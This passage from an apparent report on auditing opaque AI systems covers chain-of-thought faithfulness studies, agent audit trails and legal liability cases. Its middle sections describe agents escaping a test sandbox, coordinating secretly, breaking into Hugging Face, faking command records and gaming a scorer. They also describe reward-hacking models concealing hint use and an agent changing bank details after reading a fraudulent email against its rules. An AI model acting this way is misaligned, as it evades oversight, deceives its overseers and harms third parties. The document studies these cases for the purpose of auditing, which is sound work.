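2. Ask again with a hint that points to one of the options, such as a remark that the user favours it.
3. Keep only the cases where the hint changed the answer.
4. Count how often the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

When a hint changed its answer, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of cases. DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, did so in 39%. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so length and apparent care don't indicate that a chain of thought is complete.

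Chen's team also studied models that learned during training to exploit hints for reward. The models used the hints more and more, but acknowledged them less than 2% of the time. This is the worst result for auditors, because this is the kind of cheating they most need to find.

Young's own test covered 12 openly available models and 498 questions. The hints changed 10,276 answers. The models acknowledged the hint in between 39.7% (ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash) and 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale) of their changed answers. A model's family and training method predicted this rate better than its size did, so a company can't assume that a larger model gives a fuller account of its reasoning, and has to test the version it uses.

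The rates also depend on the classifier. Young reports that three classifiers gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart on the same 10,276 cases. For hints about the user's opinion, agreement between classifiers was as low as 0.06 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A five-point difference between two models may therefore come from the choice of classifier rather than from the models.

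A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it in the answer. The gap could also arise because answers are shorter and a keyword search counts any mention of the hint. Either way, an auditor who sees only the answers will miss most of the mentions.

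### Useful evidence even when it is incomplete

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning a hint the model was given. Suppose a model reads that a Stanford professor favours answer C, then works through an argument for C and answers C. The chain of thought omits the professor, but its argument may still have produced the answer. The paper adds that a model can also mention a hint that had no influence on its reasoning. It tested three fairly small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, so its results may not apply to the large models that companies use.

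An auditor can check whether a model relies on its written reasoning by changing the reasoning and seeing whether the answer changes. If it does, the model was using the text. Young describes experiments in which Lanham and co-authors cut Claude models' reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it. The answers changed much more often on some tasks than on others.

Baker and co-authors make a more practical defence, also summarised by Young. They argue that a chain of thought can be useful to someone watching for bad behaviour even if it doesn't mirror the whole computation, as long as it differs when the model misbehaves. Researchers call this property monitorability and distinguish it from faithfulness, since a model's account can look faithful but leave out a fact the overseer needs.

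The defence seems right, but it depends on four conditions. The task has to be hard enough that the model needs to write its steps down. A plan that runs for days has to be written somewhere, but a model can use a hint on a multiple-choice question without working anything out, which may be why models so often don't mention the hint. The developer has to avoid training the model to produce reasoning that looks good, because the model could then learn to cheat without writing about it. The words have to mean what they appear to mean, and Roger and Greenblatt have shown that models can encode hidden reasoning in ordinary-looking text. Finally, the auditor needs the original text rather than a summary.

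If an agent writes in its reasoning that it will fake a test result and then does so, the auditor has good evidence of what happened. The auditor learns much less from reasoning that contains nothing suspicious.

### What an agent's audit trail must hold

Since the model's own account may be incomplete, the auditor also needs a record of what the agent received and did. For an agent, the audit trail should hold at least:

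| Item | What to record | What it lets the auditor do |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact model and its settings | Replay the task on the same system |
| Instructions | The company's standing rules, the user's request and any messages from other agents | See what the agent had been told to do |
| Retrieved documents | Copies of emails, files and web pages as the agent read them | Find false or malicious information |
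| Tool calls | Each command and its result | Compare what the agent did with what it wrote |
| Permissions | What the agent's account could do at that moment | See which controls were missing |
| Approvals | Who approved an action and what that person saw | Judge whether the approval meant anything |
| Timestamps | The time of every action, from a single clock | Put events in order across several systems |

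Each agent needs its own login so that the other systems it uses can record which agent acted. The company should also store the audit trail where the agent can't write to it, and keep the bank's or email server's records as a second source.

### Tracing one wrong payment

Suppose the lender's purchasing agent pays 4,800 euros to a fraudster. Two weeks later the real supplier asks for its money, and an auditor opens the trail:

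| Time | Entry |
|---|---|
| 09:02:04 | Task starts with model version 4.2 and standing rules version 14, which include "Send any change of bank details to the accounts team" |
| 09:02:09 | Agent opens an invoice for 4,800 euros and the matching order |
| 09:02:15 | Agent opens an email, apparently from the supplier, that gives a new bank account |
| 09:02:21 | Reasoning text: "Invoice matches the order. Supplier details are current. Proceed to payment." |
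| 09:02:23 | Tool call: replace the supplier's bank account. Permission: agent may edit supplier records. Result: done |
| 09:02:27 | Tool call: pay 4,800 euros to the new account. Approval: none, since the limit is 5,000 euros. Result: sent |

The auditor can now say where the wrong account number came from and that the agent broke one of its rules. The agent also had permission to edit bank details, although its rules prohibited this, and no person reviewed payments under 5,000 euros. The lender can add both missing controls without knowing how the model works internally.

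The trail doesn't show why the agent ignored the rule. The agent's reasoning text never mentions the email, much as the models in the hint experiments left out the hint. To investigate, the auditor can replay the task in a copy of the system where payments are switched off. Suppose the agent changes the account in 34 of 50 replays with the email and in none of 50 without it. Then the email clearly caused the error, and the failure was not a one-off. If repeating the rule just before the payment step reduces the changes to 3 in 50 replays, the lender also has a partial remedy.

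An auditor can't tell from the trail whether the fraudster had broken into the supplier's email account or merely imitated its address, and would need the bank's records to confirm that the payment happened as logged. Who should bear the loss depends on contracts and law.

### Reconstructing the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, investigators had to reconstruct the actions of more than a thousand agents. OpenAI had been testing two models on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks, in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. Agents escaped this environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

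Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its systems on 19 July and connected it to the break-in the next day, after finding Hugging Face login credentials among files its agents had stored. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials in response to the break-in and had seen the name of an OpenAI server while investigating. Neither company could have established the link as quickly from its own records alone.

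OpenAI then let three outsiders from METR and Redwood Research, two independent research firms, work on its premises for six days. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that they had more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had left for one another on an improvised message board, and about 1,300 transcripts with the original chains of thought.

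They established from these records that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. They also traced how the agents divided up work and when the agents turned to Hugging Face. They estimated that about 700 agents joined the attack, based on an AI model's reading of the transcripts.

The investigators also tested whether their records were complete, and any auditor could do the same. They drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the agent that had written each one. In the final set of transcripts, they found the exact action behind 93 messages and the probable author of six more. In an earlier set of about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion, they could initially trace only three of 15 sampled messages about Hugging Face. Without this test, they might have mistaken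 a minority of the activity for all of it.

The transcripts gave no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them from moments when an agent saw a clock. They checked this method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. Resets of the agents' computers had also wiped parts of some transcripts.

In at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, an agent had made the record show one command while a different one ran. The investigators found only small, obvious tests but couldn't rule out subtler examples. These findings are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's report that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate these records affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. OpenAI may mean that no agent edited a log afterwards, and Wijk and colleagues didn't find that either. But a log that stores a faked result is wrong even if nobody edits it, so an auditor needs a second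 record from the tool itself.

### What the agents wanted

OpenAI concluded that the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions to their tasks online. Wijk and colleagues think they mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's technical account said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was mapping out what it could do, according to Fortune (2026).

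Wijk and colleagues' main figures come from an AI model that read the transcripts of 100 agents and tagged their apparent reasons for joining. It tagged 97 with an interest in the scorer and 89 with an interest in solutions or earlier attempts. When limited to one main motive per agent, it picked the scorer for about 60% and solutions or earlier attempts for about 30%. The investigators had no time to check these labels carefully, and they say the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

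The agents' behaviour gives some independent support to this reading. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to produce the correct answers, but they wrongly believed a scorer would also check how they had obtained them. They therefore had little reason to steal the answers, but good reason to find out how the scorer would judge them.

OpenAI's figures help explain why the agents cheated, and this evidence doesn't depend on the agents' stated reasoning being accurate. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198.

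Many agents wrote that they were exceeding their instructions, so the evidence that they knew is stronger than the evidence about their motives. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and found none that alerted one. Agents rarely wrote about deceiving people, but their silence is weaker evidence of their intentions than a written admission would be, because a model can leave out its reasons.

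The openness of these agents doesn't necessarily contradict Chen's finding that models acknowledged exploiting hints less than 2% of the time, because the tasks were very different. OpenAI also tries to avoid training on chains of thought. Wijk and colleagues think this may explain why the agents seemed unconcerned that anyone might read their reasoning. Nobody knows how much of their reasoning the agents left unwritten.

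### What stayed uncertain

The outsiders could not explain why a large group of agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. They also could not rule out later tampering with the message board, because agents had gained control of parts of OpenAI's systems by 19 July and OpenAI didn't copy the board until 20 July.

OpenAI set the limits of the review. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period as 7 to 13 July. Wijk and colleagues say that the period formally began on 26 June, but virtually all the transcripts they read dated from 7 July or later. Agents had been leaving one another messages since May, so the review did not cover the start of the behaviour. It also did not cover the behaviour's origin in training. According to OpenAI's own analysis, which no outsider has confirmed, agents increasingly probed their surroundings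 during one of the training runs behind the main model and sometimes earned reward for it.

OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report. The investigators say this removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. They accepted no payment but used free computing credits. They also admit that they made some drafting and redaction decisions partly to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong called the terms extremely restrictive and wanted the kind of access that American transport accident investigators get, with editorial independence.

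According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants later investigations to go further by examining whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would address the cause. Such an investigation could take weeks or months.

Better records alone might not have stopped the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) points out that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings. On 27 June an alert led staff to the agents' message board, and the people on call advised that the test did not have to stop. OpenAI now says its current system for monitoring chains of thought would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, given how openly the agents wrote. But the claim is about an incident OpenAI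 had already studied, so it doesn't show how well the system would catch a different one.

### Practical limits

A company that buys an agent will rarely have records as full as these. Some vendors don't show the reasoning text at all, partly because it could reveal how they trained the model. OpenAI gave the investigators the original text but let them publish only thirty excerpts, citing intellectual property. The lender could similarly ask the vendor to store the full text and let an auditor read it under a confidentiality agreement.

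Replays require the same model, but a vendor may update it without notice. The company can look for unannounced changes by running a fixed set of test tasks every week. Because answers vary between runs, it should compare error rates rather than single answers. A rise from 2 errors in 50 runs to 12 in 50 is unlikely to be due to chance. A vendor may also have good reasons to make a model unavailable. OpenAI locked away the main model after the incident, so Wijk and colleagues could not query it. A vendor that withdraws a dangerous model should keep a secure copy for investigators to test.

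Complete records also contain a lot of private information. The purchasing agent's trail includes emails, bank details and staff names. The lender can store the documents separately with tighter access controls, put only a cryptographic fingerprint of each in the main log, and delete the documents once the time for complaints has passed.

Auditors also have to read the records, which can be very long. Many of the Hugging Face transcripts ran to millions of tokens (words or parts of words), so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, do most of the reading. They estimate that this used about $400,000 in computing credits. Using the model made the investigation possible in the time available, but it missed data, reported differences that didn't exist and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, an agent had submitted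 a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description. The reviewing model did not make clear that this was deceptive, and a second review suggested that the first had overstated the problem. The investigators saw no sign that the model lied to them, but they aren't confident that they would have noticed.

An auditor who uses a model this way should measure how many violations it misses. The auditor could invent 20 violations that resemble the behaviour under investigation and hide them among the real transcripts. If the model finds 14, it probably misses a substantial share of the real ones too. A person should also read a random sample of the transcripts the model cleared, preferably after a model from a different developer has reviewed them.

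## Assigning responsibility and reporting the findings

The purchasing agent's audit trail showed how the lender came to pay a fraudster, but not who should bear the loss. The same question arises whenever an audit finds a fault in the credit model. The auditor doesn't decide who pays, but a court or regulator may rely on the audit report, so the auditor has to state precisely what each person and company did.

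### Causing a harm, being liable and having to answer

If an auditor writes only that "the provider was responsible" for a harm, readers can't tell whether the provider caused it, is liable for it or has to answer for it. Suppose the provider updates the credit model, and an engineer's mistake makes the new version divide every applicant's income by twelve. The lender doesn't repeat its tests and wrongly refuses 300 people. The engineer caused the harm. The lender may be liable, meaning the law can make it pay, because it made the decisions. It may then recover the money from the provider under their contract. The lender's head of lending has to answer for the refusals, since the regulator can ask her why the lender relied on an untested version.

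The political scientist Dennis Thompson described the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). So many people contribute to an organisation's decisions that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible. In this example, a colleague approved the engineer's update, a manager did not tell the lender about it, and an analyst at the lender skipped the tests. Each can truthfully say that the harm would not have happened if someone else had done their job.

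In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that sometimes nobody has enough control over a learning system to deserve the blame for what it does. People are normally responsible for a machine only if they can predict and control its behavior, and even the makers of a learning system can't fully predict what it will do.

One reply is that a company can assign duties in advance to people who don't need to understand the model. For the lender, they might be:

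| Duty | Who holds it | What would count as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Approve the model for use | Head of lending | Approving it without tests on the lender's own applicants |
| Give notice of new versions | Provider | Changing the model without telling the lender |
| Repeat the tests on each version | Lender's model risk team | Letting an untested version make decisions |
| Suspend the model | A named executive | Continuing to use it after the error rate passes an agreed limit |
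| Compensate applicants | Lender | Refusing to pay because the provider made the mistake |

The head of lending, for example, only has to find out whether anyone tested the version in use. The reply therefore works for most failures, as long as people have the means to do what the company asks. An analyst asked to test the new version needs to be able to query it.

Even when everyone does their duty, the model may refuse someone a loan because of a defect that no reasonable test would have found. Nobody then deserves blame, but the law can still make the lender pay without proof of fault. The responsibility gap Matthias describes is therefore much less of a problem for compensation than for blame.

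### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Companies have tried to pass responsibility to the software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia heard from a man who had booked flights after his grandmother died. The airline's chatbot told him he could apply for the reduced bereavement fare afterwards. Air Canada refused to pay because its policy, on another page of the same website, ruled out late applications. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

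The tribunal rejected this and awarded him about 650 Canadian dollars in damages. It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.

The chatbot's opacity did not affect the proof, because the customer had a screenshot of its answer and nobody had to explain how the chatbot had produced it. Similarly, a refused loan applicant can use her bank statement to prove that the lender's letter misstates her debt. If she suspects that the model discriminates, that is much harder to prove, because no single letter can show it.

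### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening software and was turned down every time. In 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers. Workday replied that it only sells software and that American employment discrimination laws don't cover it.

In the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California let the main claims proceed. The laws define an employer to include "any agent" of an employer. Mobley's complaint alleges that Workday's customers handed over to it the job of rejecting or advancing applicants, which employers traditionally do themselves. If that is true, Workday could be liable as their agent. Lin rejected the separate argument that Workday was an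 employment agency, because it doesn't find candidates for employers.

At the hearing, Judge Lin asked Workday's lawyers to imagine a vendor selling a tool that it knows will screen out everyone who attended a historically Black college, without the employers knowing. Workday's counsel accepted that nobody could sue an employer for intentional discrimination unless it knew what was happening. Lin concluded that, without liability for agents, it seemed nobody would be liable. This is the basic problem with an opaque model bought from a vendor, since the employer doesn't know how its decisions come about and the vendor, which does know, denies making them.

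Lin also saw no reason to treat software differently from people. She cited a 1982 case in which an appeals court held an outside benefits administrator liable for using mortality tables that gave men higher payments. The court did not ask whether the administrator used an automated tool.

In June 2026 she also let claims under California's discrimination law proceed. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that she rejected Workday's argument that its liability must depend on that of its customers. Under California law, an agent is directly liable for its own part in the conduct.

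These rulings held only that Workday could be liable if the allegations are true, not that it discriminated. They also concern employment, so a court hearing a credit case need not follow them. Still, a provider whose model effectively refuses applicants would be unwise to rely on the defence that it only sells software.

Connecticut's SB 5, in force since October 2026, bars employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026).

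### What opacity did to the proof

Mobley could not see how the software treated him, so his complaint relied on timing. He applied for one job at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later. Judge Lin accepted that rejections in the middle of the night made an automated decision plausible. That was enough for the case to proceed, but the applicants need much more evidence to win.

The best evidence might be Workday's own bias tests. But in May 2026 a magistrate judge ruled that Workday could keep the data from those tests secret, according to *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood). Workday's lawyers had selected the data, and the main purpose of the tests was legal advice, so attorney-client privilege applied. Workday had told customers in a fact sheet that it tests for bias, but the judge held that this did not waive the privilege.

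This rule is defensible because companies may look harder for problems if opponents can't use the results against them. But the rule also lets a company advertise its testing while withholding what it found. Maatman and colleagues advise companies to run such tests under the direction of lawyers. A lender that tests its credit model as part of ordinary validation would find it harder to claim privilege, since validation serves a business purpose.

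The applicants also asked for the records of people who had applied to Workday's customers. The same judge held that Workday did not control those records, because it had no right to demand them from its customers. Yet some customers had told the applicants to get the data from Workday. The judge encouraged the parties to resolve this among themselves.

The latest dispute is about whether the applicants can sue as a group. According to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, they argue that Workday used the same screening design for all its customers, so a court can decide once whether that design produces unequal results. Their remaining discrimination claims don't require proof of intent.

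Workday opposed this in two filings on 10 November 2026, described in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday says that two companies built the three disputed features, using different data, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on. It also wants to break up a group of more than 15,000 people who joined the case over age discrimination. The court had provisionally approved that group in May 2025. Workday says that for most of them there is no evidence that its AI features scored or screened them. The applicants' expert did not analyse age, because the data they had obtained did not include it.

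Workday pointed out that the applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or no reply, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that hadn't. One would expect this if the features made no difference. But most applicants for most jobs are rejected or get no reply, so the comparison can't show whether rejection rates differed between groups. Finding that out would require records that the applicants couldn't get from Workday.

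Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi* reports that there have been few lawsuits over such tools and that experts think many applicants may not know employers use them.

For the lender, a log of which model version scored each applicant would settle the question that Workday now disputes. The contract should also state which company must produce the records if an applicant sues. Otherwise, each company may send the applicant to the other.

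### When a person reviews the decision

In its defence, Workday also told ITPro that customers keep full control of hiring and that its tools have "human oversight at their core" (ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*). This defence depends on how well the customers' staff review applications. If the software rejected Mobley at night, within an hour of his applying, a recruiter probably never saw his application.

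Legislators also rely on human review. California's SB 947 prohibits employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss staff. If they rely mainly on such a system, a person must corroborate the decision, according to Mondaq's *California Closes Legislative Session With Significant AI And Privacy Developments*. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 30 September 2026. The law takes effect on 1 July 2027.

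The evidence for human review is poor. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, examined 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly can't do the oversight they require. He thinks the policies can make matters worse by making faulty systems seem safe. He would require organisations to show that their form of oversight works before they rely on it.

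A loan officer who reviews the lender's refusals needs the authority to overturn one without asking her manager, and the lender shouldn't mark her down for overturning too many. She needs the applicant's documents as well as the score and its explanation, because without the documents she can't notice that a credit bureau recorded a debt twice.

She also needs enough time for each case. If she reviews 150 refusals in an eight-hour day, she has just over three minutes for each. If comparing the figures with the documents takes ten minutes, she can properly review only 48 a day, and the other 102 get no real check. The lender would do better to give her 48 cases, some close to the cutoff and some chosen at random, and to stop claiming that a person reviews every refusal.

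An auditor can tell little from how often officers overturn refusals. An officer who overturns none of 5,000 refusals may be working with an excellent model or may be accepting whatever it recommends. The auditor can find out which by planting known errors among the cases. The lender could also have officers decide a sample of cases before they see the score. If their decisions often differ from the model's, but they almost never overturn it once they have seen the score, they are probably deferring to the score.

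A weak review can also harm the reviewer. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed for a failure in an automated system they barely controlled (*Moral Crumple Zones*, 2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the operator takes the blame, which protects the system and its makers.

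A loan officer with three minutes per case is an obvious person to blame for a mistaken refusal, because her name is on it and the audit trail shows that she clicked "confirm". An auditor who reports this as human error should also report how many cases she had that day, what information she could see and who set her workload.

### Limited and reasonable assurance

Accountants have long had to state how much confidence readers can place in their reports, and AI auditors can use the same terms. ISAE 3000, an international standard for checking information other than past financial statements, describes two levels of assurance.

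For reasonable assurance, the auditor gathers enough evidence to make the risk of a wrong conclusion low and words the conclusion positively, for example "the lender's statement is correct in all material respects". Limited assurance requires less work and leaves more risk, and the auditor words the conclusion negatively, for example that "nothing has come to our attention" to suggest that the statement is wrong. A customer might think these two conclusions mean the same thing.

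Suppose an auditor checks 20 of a lender's refusal letters and finds no wrong reasons. At 95% confidence, up to 14% of all the lender's letters could still be wrong. If the auditor checks 300 and finds none, the figure falls to about 1%. The auditor could report finding no wrong reasons after either test, although the second is much stronger evidence that errors are rare.

Both levels of assurance need a definite claim to check. "The model is fair" is too vague, but an auditor with complete records could give reasonable assurance that "between March and August, group B's approval rate was at least 80% of group A's." No number of queries would support reasonable assurance that the model contains no backdoor. An auditor should decline to give even a limited conclusion on that claim, because readers will mistake a limited conclusion for a clean result.

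### What the report should contain

A California law, AB 1405, requires the report on any audit it covers to include the audit's scope and objectives, the results with supporting documents, remedies for any deficiencies, and the audit's limitations. The report must also state whether the company followed its own safety standards, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*.

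When reporting on an opaque model, the auditor should also state what access the provider gave, which requests the provider refused, and when the auditor set each threshold. The report should include the failed checks, even those the lender has since fixed.

The lender's marketing department might want to publish this conclusion:

> Independent auditors have confirmed that our credit model is fair, explainable and free of hidden behaviour.

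With invented results, the auditor could support this one:

> We tested version 7.1 of the credit model on applications that the lender received between 1 March and 31 August. We could send test applications and read the scores, but the provider refused our request for the weights and training data. We set all thresholds before testing. The lender approved 40% of group A and 34% of group B, with 5,000 applicants in each group. The impact ratio was 0.85 (95% interval 0.81 to 0.89), which is above our threshold of 0.8. We also checked 400 randomly drawn refusal letters. In 360 of them (90%), improving the main stated reason raised the score more than improving a random feature did. Our threshold was 95%, so the letters failed this test. We did not test how many of the refused applicants would have repaid. Our tests cannot rule out a backdoor, and these findings do not apply to later versions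 of the model.

The first conclusion describes the model as "fair" because it passed one test, and omits the test it failed. It also doesn't specify a model version, so the lender could keep using the conclusion after every update. The second conclusion is less welcome to the lender, but a regulator could act on it, and another auditor with the same access could repeat the work. Even so, "above our threshold of 0.8" shows only that the model passed a test the auditor chose. Regulation B sets no such threshold, and an applicant from group B may reasonably think a six-point gap needs an explanation.

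### Who checks the auditors

Anyone can call themselves an AI auditor in most places. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, covers how an organisation manages AI, including its policies, risk assessments and allocation of duties. A company can pay a certification body to check whether it meets the standard. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for those certification bodies, such as the competence of their staff. A certificate is evidence that the company has a procedure for testing its models, but not that a particular model passed.

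California is the first American state to regulate who may audit AI, according to Mondaq. Governor Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026. AB 1405 sets up a public register of AI auditors, and from 1 January 2029 nobody may sell or conduct a covered audit in California without registering. SB 813 creates a voluntary higher tier of "independent verification organizations", which must show the state that they know how to assess AI risks. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said that the industry can't be left to "simply grade its own homework" (CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*).

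Neither law requires companies to have an audit. AB 1405 covers only audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law, so it may not cover an audit of the lender's letters under the federal rules. SB 813 gives companies a reason to volunteer, because an audit under that law is relevant but not conclusive if someone sues over harm from a model. This incentive conflicts with the one created by the privilege ruling in the Workday case, since a company can't benefit in court from an audit it keeps secret.

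Nine days later Newsom brought some of the deadlines forward in the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), whose preamble cites AI agents that had worked, sometimes together, to defeat companies' security measures. The state must now publish its criteria for the higher tier by 1 May 2027. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* gives 1 December 2027 as the deadline for key work on the register, while Mondaq gives both that date and 1 May. The order also asked for advice by 16 November 2026 on whether to place independent auditors inside the laboratories that build the most advanced models.

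The federal government has preferred self-regulation. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for each company to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court, as NDTV Profit reported in *‘Robust Internal Control’* (2026). A signatory company could drop its auditor after a bad report without breaking any law.

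### Independence, and auditors' own opaque tools

Auditors who want to be rehired have a reason to be lenient. AB 1405 addresses some of these conflicts of interest by barring auditors from evaluating their own earlier work and from accepting an audit if a financial or other interest would likely impair their objectivity. It also bars them from assigning anyone to the audit who was materially responsible for its subject at the company within the previous 12 months.

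Legislators weakened one of the bill's rules while revising it. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit. The final version bars them from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are taking part in the audit, as the successive summaries in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) show. An auditor can therefore write a favourable report and apply to the company as soon as the audit ends. Members of the public can report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor from the register, but it will rarely learn of a test that an auditor chose not to run. To make audits more independent, a regulator could choose the auditor itself and charge the company for the work.

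Licensed accountants are exempt from some of AB 1405's requirements because their profession has its own rules. But many accounting firms now use AI tools to search clients' accounts for suspicious entries, and their staff often can't explain why a tool flagged one payment and not another. Britain's Financial Reporting Council, which regulates auditors, found in 2025 that the six largest firms did not formally monitor how automated tools affected the quality of their audits.

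An unexplained flag does little harm if the accountant uses it only as a lead, because she then checks the invoice and the bank record and bases her conclusion on those. The entries that the tool did not flag are a harder problem. Suppose the tool searches two million entries and flags 500. If she checks only those 500, her opinion on the rest depends entirely on a model that she can't explain. She can test the model by drawing 300 unflagged entries at random and checking them against the documents. If all 300 are correct, she can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of the unflagged entries are wrong, but that could still be about 20,000 entries.
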